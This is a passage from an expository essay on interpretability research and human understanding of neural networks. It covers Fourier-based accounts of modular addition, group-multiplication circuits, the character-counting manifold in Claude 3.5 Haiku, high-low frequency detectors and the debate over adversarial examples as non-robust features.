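One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were perfect, but the margin would be small. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours. With all three frequencies, the margin rises to 3.50, because the wrong candidates that score high at one frequency score low at another.

The problem is much worse with 113 numbers. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, just short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, which rules it out. A candidate that is wrong by 16 scores well at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but it scores −0.56 at frequency 52. A reader can now predict how a damaged network would fail. If it had only frequency 14, it would tend to confuse answers that are 8 apart. This prediction takes one multiplication, and it is the sort that de Regt's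 test of intelligibility requires.

### Waves in the weights

Nanda and colleagues found the method by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. The network's stored coordinates made substantial use of six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. A weighted sum of five cosine terms reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's scores for every pair and every candidate, almost one and a half million numbers in all. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed.

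Regular waves could still be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers removed frequencies from the network's scores and measured the loss, a number that falls as the network assigns higher probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When they instead blocked the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sine and cosine for each key frequency, the network did worse than random guessing.

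They also calculated, for each stage of training, how well the network would do on all pairs with only the key frequencies, and how well it would do on the training pairs without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs and the key frequencies played no part. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, but its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped only afterwards, as the training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The rotation method had therefore formed gradually, well before it could be detected from test accuracy.

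This is an impressive use of an explanation, but it worked in retrospect. The calculations used frequencies taken from the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues said that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. The network may also have been so readable partly because it was examined after grokking, when a network is unusually tidy. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point to evidence that a network's internal complexity rises while it memorises and falls again as it starts to generalise.

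### Clock or pizza

The account left a middle step unexplained. The identities require multiplication, but a neuron only adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that two of the attention heads do some multiplying, and that the neurons' activations contain the right products. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that they never explained how the neurons produce scores of the required form. It proposes that the neurons jointly carry out numerical integration, estimating the area under a curve by adding up the areas of many thin strips.

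In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised a bigger problem by reporting that some very similar networks use a different method. They called the rotation method the clock and the other method the pizza. They compared two networks trained on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention, which gave both numbers equal weight and so could not multiply them.

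The pizza method also starts with numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points. This midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. Doubling the angle of that line gives the angle of the sum. It doesn't matter which side of the centre the midpoint is on, because the two directions differ by half a turn, which doubles to a full turn. The network can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that set negative totals to zero. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, which gives the method its name.

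The method has a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although one sum is 8 and the other is 10. More generally, the further apart two numbers are on the circle, the weaker the signal, and the score becomes

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the new factor multiplies the three columns of the table by 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. The right answer still scores highest, but its lead shrinks from 3.50 to about 1.52.

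Zhong and colleagues tested the different predictions that follow from the two methods. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. When they reduced this network to a single circle, it got only 33% of sums right and always failed when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference between the numbers. Someone who had learned both methods could have predicted these errors from the picture of the midpoint.

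Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two methods. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and looked at each neuron's total before the cut-off at zero. Each total is roughly one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*. They proved that if the two waves are always in step, the group can represent only the pizza's disc of averaged points. They also found the disc in one of Zhong and colleagues' own clock networks, where two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. After surveying hundreds of networks, they concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

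They make a strong case that the two kinds of network share an early stage. It is less clear that the networks share a whole algorithm, because Zhong and colleagues' networks made different errors when reduced to one circle, and later stages could use the same disc differently. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

The formula for the network's final score has held up better than the explanation of its intermediate steps. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), published more than three years after the original work, still describes networks of this kind with sums of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), and tests that description by keeping and removing frequencies. As with Othello-GPT's board, researchers knew what the network represented before they agreed on how it did so.

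### Rival accounts of shuffling

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another is always equivalent to a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a system like this a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one method for all finite groups. The network would turn each element into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and score each candidate answer by how well it matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method reduces to the one Nanda and colleagues had found. For the rearrangements of five objects, two sets of matrices accounted for about 85% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing the rest did not hurt its performance.

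Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, for example all the shuffles that move the first object to fifth place. A typical neuron receives one number for each of the two shuffles, and the numbers cancel if and only if the combined shuffle belongs to the neuron's set, so a neuron that fires rules out every shuffle in its set. Enough of these exclusions leave a single answer. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the network multiplied matrices. They also proved that counting shared cosets would produce scores that correlate with those of the matrix method, so much of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts.

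They found a way to test the coset account against the matrix method. If the coset account is right, the cut-off at zero is unhelpful, because a neuron outputs zero both when its inputs cancel and when their sum is negative. Replacing the cut-off with an absolute value should therefore improve the network, even though it was never trained with one. When they tried this on 128 networks, accuracy was perfect and the loss fell, which the matrix method gave no reason to expect. This is the most persuasive prediction in the dispute because it is odd, specific and easy to derive once you understand how the neurons work.

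Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two sides. They found that the matrices are relevant and work by permuting a small, fixed set of vectors, which links them to the cosets. They also proposed a stricter way to judge an explanation. A small network's accuracy can be measured by running it on every input, but a good explanation should let a program guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation. Their explanation did this three times faster than running every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone yielded no useful guarantee.

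Like de Regt's test, this standard favors explanations that make it possible to draw conclusions without doing the full computation, but here a program draws them. An explanation could score well and still be too intricate for any person to use. The guarantee is therefore evidence that the explanation is accurate and compact, but only indirect evidence that people understand the network.

### The search for one description

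Several groups have since looked for a description that covers all these solutions. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, based theirs on the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only 10 is in both sets. The theorem cannot be applied directly to 113, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle.

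On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of implementing the same algorithm. This general description leaves out much of what Zhong and colleagues wanted to explain, but it makes a new prediction that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. Multiplying the modulus by ten should therefore add just a few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, both prime and composite, and the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

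He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tried to explain one simple kind of network completely. It has no attention, and with a modulus of 23 it uses all 11 available frequencies. Each neuron's output is noisy and biased, but the neurons at each frequency have evenly spread starting points on the circle, so their errors cancel, much as in a majority vote. The frequencies emerge from a competition within each neuron during training, in which the one that starts out strongest and best aligned comes to dominate. In principle, somebody could therefore predict a neuron's final frequency from its random starting weights. The proofs cover a simplified version of the network, but few explanations of any network trace what it learns back to its starting weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports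 the same pattern, with one frequency per neuron and aligned starting points, in a generalised form of the task.

### The mathematics that people already had

Modular multiplication shows how much these successes depend on choosing the right mathematics. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found that multiplication had seemed to need a messier algorithm than addition because of the order in which earlier researchers listed the numbers. When they applied the usual Fourier transform to networks that multiply modulo a prime, the networks appeared to use every frequency, with no clear pattern.

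Multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power of the same base and replaced by its exponent, or discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and 4 is 3⁴ while 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 5 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 9, then subtract 6 because the powers repeat after six steps. The result is 3³, or 6, which is correct because 20 is 6 modulo 7. Nguyen trained a network to multiply modulo 113 and relisted the numbers by exponent before applying the Fourier transform. In the new order, 496 of the 512 neurons had a single clear frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order, and the network relied on four frequencies. Nguyen's evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations, without interventions, so it is weaker than the evidence for addition. About 80% of the networks trained from other random starts showed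 the same mechanism.

The case resembles the failure of linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT, where the better description was "mine" and "theirs". Anyone could think of that description, but here only someone who knows about discrete logarithms would think to list the numbers as 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and so on.

A defender of the familiarity view could fairly claim part of this success. Everyone who can read a clock has added by rotation, and Zhong and colleagues introduce the method with a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. But the clock face does not explain why frequencies 14 and 35 complement each other, or why a network should improve when its neurons take absolute values. People worked that out using waves and groups, concepts that had become natural to them through training. To that extent, the adding network favours the fluency view. The evidence is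 informal, though, because the predictions came from the researchers who developed the explanations. None of these studies taught the theory to newcomers and compared their predictions with those of people who had not learned it.

The skills also existed before the networks did. Fourier analysis is about two centuries old, and mathematicians have studied groups of shuffles for about as long. Stander and colleagues list other advantages they had over anyone studying a real-world model, including a small network and access to every possible input, and they still found the work difficult. The adding network shows that people can understand a method quite unlike their own when their mathematics already has the concepts for it, but it is not evidence that they could understand features for which nobody has yet developed the mathematics. Researchers studying such features might see a little of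 every frequency and no pattern, as the first researchers did in the multiplying network, and have no better transform to try.

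## How a language model counts characters in a line

Language models in everyday use are far larger than the adding network and learn from text of every kind, so methods that worked on the small network might have failed on them. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues tried such methods on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They studied a modest skill, starting a new line at the right point.

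### Counting without seeing the page

Many emails, court rulings and source code files have lines of limited width. A person typing such text can see when the next word will not fit. A language model receives only tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. These numbers do not show how many characters each word or piece contains.

One test passage has lines of up to 50 characters. Its last line is 42 characters long so far and ends with "also called". The name of a chemical element comes next. "Tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, including the space before it, so it fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should output a line break first. To get this right, the model has to infer the maximum width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, subtract that count from the width, and compare the remaining space with the length of a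 word it has not yet produced.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put in new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line. The quantities it needs for this are familiar, but they take an unfamiliar form in its activations.

### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe on an early layer's activations accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the character count. This is consistent with the model representing the count as a single quantity that grows along one direction. But a linear probe would also succeed if the counts lay along a curve shaped like a spiral staircase, because height alone would give the count.

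To find the shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions in which these 150 points differ most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation. Within them, the points form one twisting curve, with neighbouring counts next to each other. In the first three directions, the curve looks much like a helix, or corkscrew. It is a one-dimensional manifold, because a single number gives the position along it, however many dimensions it bends through.

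A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without large activations or many dimensions. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to survive noise, so the activation for 150 would be enormous compared with the one for 1. Giving each count its own direction would take up 150 dimensions that the model needs for other things. The curve's bends also make some distant counts point in partly similar directions. The researchers saw the same pattern when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracting its near neighbours and repelling the rest, so fitting many counts into few dimensions may be enough to explain the strange shape.

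Interventions showed that the model uses the curve. Deleting the six directions substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum passage, the researchers also subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six directions.

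Several attention heads build the curve together, each contributing a rough estimate of the count. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends to the last line break, and its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. It then stops attending to the break, and its output indicates about 40, adjusted if the recent tokens are unusually short or long. The output of each first-layer head is little more than a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five of these heads account for 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads across two layers account for 97%.

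### Turning one curve against another

The model stores the widths of earlier lines at the line breaks, as points on a similar curve. An attention head compares these widths with the current character count. It transforms a list of numbers from the current token and another from each earlier token, then computes their dot product by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The higher the dot product, the more information the head copies from that earlier token.

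A circle is enough to show how this can detect the edge of the text. Suppose that a count of *i* characters sits at the angle *wi*, and a width of *k* characters at the angle *wk*. The dot product of the two points is cos(*w*(*k* − *i*)), which is highest when the line is exactly full. If the head first turns the counts forward by *d* characters, the dot product becomes

cos(*w*(*k* − *i* − *d*)),

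which is highest when *d* characters remain. The adding network scores its candidate answers with a formula of the same form. With counts and widths on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to *i* × *k*, which only keeps growing as the line gets longer and has no peak near the edge.

The real curves have more bends than a circle, but the head turns them in this same way. Before the transformation, the cosine between the direction for a count and the direction for a width is at most about 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction. Afterwards, it is close to 1 when the width is slightly greater than the count. The head therefore attends to the earlier line break when the edge is near, whatever the width of the text.

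One such head would not be enough, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Gurnee and colleagues report that after finding the first head, they correctly predicted that there must be others. The heads usually come in sets of about three, and each head in a set turns the curve by a different amount and is most informative over a different range. Their summed output traces an evenly spaced curve, mostly in two dimensions. The prediction is a good example of meeting de Regt's test, because it came from seeing what the geometry required and not from a calculation.

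### Whether the next word fits

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions. The cases where the two are equal then form a straight border between breaking the line and continuing it, so the model can choose between them with a simple weighted sum. The researchers tested a border of this kind, drawn in three dimensions, on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, it would rank them correctly 91% of the time.

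This part of the account is less complete. Gurnee and colleagues do not explain what happens when the next word consists of several tokens, or how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length. It might use the longest line, for example, or an average of recent ones.

The researchers found a way to make the model miscount. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in files that record changes to computer code they attend instead to the characters "@@", which are a sensible place to start counting there. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the break. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most reduced the probability of a break only moderately, and the few that greatly disrupted it were mostly ones used in code.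 Nobody would expect this error just from knowing that the model counts characters, and the researchers did not predict it from the geometry either. They had to look through other kinds of text to learn what else these heads attend to.

### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues began with a dictionary of ten million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and found ten that respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and those for higher counts cover wider ranges. For most counts, two features are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely. The ten features correspond to points along the curve, and interpolating between them recovers nearly all of it. The features therefore describe the count about as accurately as the curve does.

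The geometric description is much shorter than the feature description once the model uses the count. Describing an edge-detecting head in terms of features means listing how strongly each count feature combines with each width feature. With ten of each, that would be a hundred numbers. In geometric terms, the head turns one curve by a few characters. The researchers call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax". The geometric description also explains the pattern in the hundred numbers, which would otherwise look like separate facts.

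The curve is harder to use, though, because nobody can picture six dimensions. People have to look at it three directions at a time and reason about the rest with rotations and dot products. These tools are standard for anyone trained in linear algebra, but a reader without that training will find the description "active between 35 and 55 characters" easier to use, as de Regt's theory would predict.

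The researchers still needed the dictionary to find the curve. They first tried using only probes and interventions, but made little progress because they did not know to separate line width from character count, or that the width appears only at line breaks.

Counting may also be an unusually tidy case. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar counting features with three dictionaries of different sizes. But in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders often split such curves untidily. Some entries cover a narrow stretch and others overlap redundantly, so someone who inspects the entries one by one can miss the curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead search for groups of entries that tend to occur together or exclude each other, and argue that researchers should treat geometric objects as the basic units of interpretability.

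### Weekdays, months and sums

Researchers had found curved representations in language models before. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another. They asked two models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In early layers, they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation at that token with an average. This changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation for that day.

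Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add using a version of the clock method. In GPT-J, one of the three, attention heads bring together the helices for the two numbers being added, and later layers produce the helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which also stayed unclear longest in the adding network.

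*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition, without using its circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction produced the ordinary sum, or the sum plus 100, over 60% of the time. The addition uses number circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but none with period 12.

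Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the weekday circle is a continuous curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported that distances along such curves match distances in the model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues found smooth changes only when they moved the activation in a layer close to the output. When they moved it in an early layer, the behaviour changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. The gaps between days also don't seem to represent the time of day. Moving the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

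This objection is weaker against the counting curve, because ordinary text supplies activations for all 150 points along it, whereas the weekday circle has only seven points. Gupta and colleagues did not test counting or any continuous quantity. Feucht and colleagues' result is a reason not to infer a computation from a shape, but Gurnee and colleagues also traced how particular attention heads use the curve.

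### Using the curve to repair a model

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes counting curves similar to Haiku's in several openly available models, usually in somewhat later layers. A smaller model can predict line breaks better than a larger one. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% correctly, while the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7%, which T-Tech attributes to differences in training data.

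In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used the geometry to improve line breaking in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's character counts lie roughly on a helix, and before this training it misplaced line breaks by 13.5 characters on average. Training it to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without ever rewarding a correct line break, reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the right answers. Choosing that target required a fairly accurate account of the representation.

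When Todd and colleagues copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9 characters. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from other changes that the training caused, which the geometric account does not identify.

The tools used on small networks also worked on a production model, but the resulting explanation is less complete. It covers only one narrow skill, and it has no single formula for Haiku's line breaks like the one for the adding network's scores.

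A defender of the familiarity view could add that a typist would recognise everything the model represents here. Knowing that Haiku counts characters is enough to predict most of its line breaks. Predicting what happens inside the model requires the geometry, which explains, for example, why a single edge-detecting head would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17. The case therefore supports the fluency view only for representations with an unfamiliar form and familiar content. The familiar content also made the work possible, because the researchers found the shape of the curve by sorting activations by a quantity they already knew how to count.

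## High-low frequency detectors and non-robust features in image classifiers

Gurnee and colleagues knew from the start that Haiku had to count characters, so they found only how it represented the count strange. In image classifiers, researchers have also found features that surprised them by what they represent. One of these, the high-low frequency detector, is now easy to explain and recognise. Others, known as non-robust features, help networks classify photographs correctly, but nobody can point to one in a photograph.

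### Fifteen unexpected units

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label such as "bagel" or "robin". Its early layers usually contain units that respond to edges and curves, which are unsurprising because neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals' brains. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 unexpected units in one early layer of a classifier called InceptionV1. Each seemed to respond when one side of a small patch of the image had a high spatial frequency and the other side had a low one. Spatial frequency is how rapidly an image varies from place to place, so it is high for gravel and low for a clear sky.

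"High-Low Frequency Detectors" reports three checks of this description. The first started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to activate a unit more strongly. The resulting pictures had a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other, even when the procedure also rewarded variety.

Next, they looked up the real photographs that activated the units most. Many showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed a change of texture with no boundary between objects, such as where brushed metal meets the shiny screen of an MP3 player. The units therefore respond to more than the edges of objects.

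Finally, they drew artificial images with a different frequency on each side, then rotated them and varied the ratio between the frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle.

### From textures to the edges of objects

The weights show how the network builds these detectors. Every detector takes input from the same two groups of units in the previous layer, one for fine textures and one for smooth ones. A detector for fine texture on the left has positive weights from the fine-texture units on the left and negative weights from those on the right. The signs are reversed for the smooth-texture units. Rotating this arrangement gives the detectors for other orientations.

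Schubert and colleagues confirmed the grouping with a standard method for splitting a table of numbers into a few recurring patterns. It recovered one pattern for high frequencies and one for low. When they tested these on artificial images with a single texture, each responded to the expected frequencies, mostly regardless of the texture's direction.

The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find where objects end. Of the 20 units with the strongest connections to them, eight help detect boundaries. Cameras often leave the background out of focus, so a change from sharp to blurred is evidence of a boundary even where the colours on both sides match. The boundary units combine this evidence with edges and colour contrasts. They usually respond in much the same way whether the fine texture is on the left or the right, since an object can be on either side of a boundary.

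Someone who has learned this can anticipate some of the network's errors. The MP3 player, for example, should give the boundary units some evidence that the metal and the screen are separate objects. But Schubert and colleagues inferred the detectors' contribution from the weights and did not delete the detectors to measure how the boundary units changed, so the size of the contribution is uncertain.

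Similar detectors appear in three other classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50), always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. An AlexNet trained on photographs of places also has likely candidates. The detectors are therefore probably a useful response to ordinary photographs, not an accident of one network.

### Similar cells in mice

Schubert and colleagues suggested that animals might detect changes in frequency too. Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something close to this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording from thousands of cells in the first stage of the visual cortex. They trained a neural network to predict each cell's responses and used it to design images that should all activate a given cell strongly but differ from one another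 as much as possible.

For many cells, the designed images had one part that always contained the same pattern and another that could contain any piece of a particular texture. In about three-quarters of the cells examined, the texture part had the higher spatial frequencies. When the researchers showed live mice images with this two-part structure, the cells responded 86% as strongly as they did to the original designs. Images with texture throughout produced responses only 31% as strong. University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026) contrasts these cells with the textbook kinds, which respond to edges between light and dark.

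Ding and colleagues say the cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors, but the match is not exact. The mouse cells need a specific pattern in their low-frequency part, whereas the network's units respond to smooth textures in general. The link with object boundaries is less certain, because the researchers tested it only in their model of the cells. In that model, 99% of the cells responded most to images containing a boundary, and 39% preferred a boundary defined only by a difference in frequency.

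Ding and colleagues cite evidence that people often take the higher-frequency region to be the object and the other to be the background. The network's surprising feature therefore resembles a cue that human vision already uses, although most people have no word for it.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. In a famous case, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and a classifier confidently labelled it a gibbon, although people saw no difference. An attacker can make such an image by calculating how each pixel should change to make the wrong label more likely, changing the pixels slightly, and repeating this while keeping the total change below a set limit.

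Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks making these errors were often responding to patterns that really do help to classify photographs. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so it does not favor ears or a tail over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. Many researchers had regarded the errors as aberrations, caused for instance by a network fitting accidental details of its training data.

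Their definitions are simplest with two classes. Let *y* be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature *f* is any function that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. The feature is useful if the average of

*y* × *f*(*x*)

is positive, which means that it tends to be high for dogs and low for cats. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst allowed change *δ* to every image, that is, the change that makes

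*y* × *f*(*x* + *δ*)

as low as possible. A useful, non-robust feature has a positive average on normal images, but the adversary can push the average below zero.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both useful and fragile. A colour image 32 pixels square consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number differs slightly between dogs and cats, averaging 0.05 standard deviations above its overall mean for one animal and 0.05 below it for the other. A guess based on one number would be right only 52% of the time. But if the numbers vary independently, a classifier that adds up the evidence from all of them will be right about 99.7% of the time, because the small differences accumulate while the random variation mostly cancels out. If an adversary shifts each number by 0.1 standard deviations towards the other animal, every difference is reversed and the classifier is wrong about 99.7%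 of the time, although the image has changed very little.

Real pixels are not independent, but in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) built a feature this way from photographs of trucks and frogs, adding together many fragile features. Goh also found a flaw in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that meets the definition, even though all its usefulness comes from the robust part.

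### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test their proposal, Ilyas and colleagues needed training images in which only the non-robust features matched the labels. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then assigned each training image a new class by a fixed rule, which might turn all cats into dogs, for example. They altered each image slightly until the classifier gave the new class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks wrong because it contains apparently normal pictures of cats labelled "dog".

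A new network trained from scratch on these images classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. If it had learned only from visible shapes, it would have called cats "dogs" and scored below the 10% expected by chance.

In a second version, they chose the new labels at random, so that the visible shapes were neither helpful nor misleading. They also repeated both versions with a restricted set of photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. The accuracies on ordinary test photographs were:

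| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The tiny alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class. Otherwise, learning from them would not have helped the network on the test.

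Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. They used a network trained to resist adversarial changes to build a new version of each training image. They started from an unrelated photograph and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the network's second-to-last layer. The new images should therefore contain mostly the features that the resistant network used. A network given ordinary training on these images became fairly resistant. When the researchers built the images with an ordinary network instead, a network trained on them classified well but had almost no resistance.

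The theory also helps explain why an alteration designed for one network often misleads others. If separately trained networks share non-robust features, the networks that learn most from the mislabelled images should be the most vulnerable to alterations designed for the original network. Ilyas and colleagues found this pattern across five types of network.

### Bugs, leaks and copied errors

Six comments on these experiments, published in the online journal *Distill*, mostly narrowed the claim. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each repeated the mislabelling experiment successfully.

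The alterations might have contained faint traces of robust features, such as a little more blue in a picture labelled "plane". Goh (2019) tested for this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the images with random labels, but only 6.8% after training on those with labels changed by the fixed rule. The second result is below chance, so the fixed-rule experiment is better evidence for non-robust features, even though its headline accuracy is lower.

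Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran's method pushes one network towards the wrong answer while pushing ten others towards the right one. Standard alterations misled a newly trained network in 52% or 83% of cases, depending on how the attack measured their size, while Nakkiran's did so in less than 2%. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these examples, the new network learned to match visible shapes to the wrong labels, giving fewer than 3% of ordinary photographs the correct label and over 70% the label that the rule would assign.

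In Nakkiran's experiments with standard alterations, the new networks gave the correct label to 24% or 33% of ordinary photographs, and the rule's label to 40% or 27%. They had apparently learned from both kinds of feature.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the alterations were necessary. Wallace briefly trained a classifier, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labeled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carried information about the first network, and that the second network had partly copied the first.

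Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had proposed feature copying themselves. If the first network's features had been useless on real photographs, copying them would not have helped. They also said they had never meant to deny that some adversarial examples are bugs. Their reply answers Wallace's main point, but it also shows that learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of imperceptible features. In their own example, a classifier that mistakes a horse on grass for a frog can pass on the link between green backgrounds and frogs, which anyone can see. The case for imperceptible features depends instead on how small the alterations are.

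### Guessing the machine's answer

Applying De Regt's test of intelligibility to a classifier would mean asking people to predict how it will respond to an adversarial image. Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran a similar test in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. Many of their images were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74% of the time. They also did better than chance on images that looked like television static and on handwritten digits with altered pixels.

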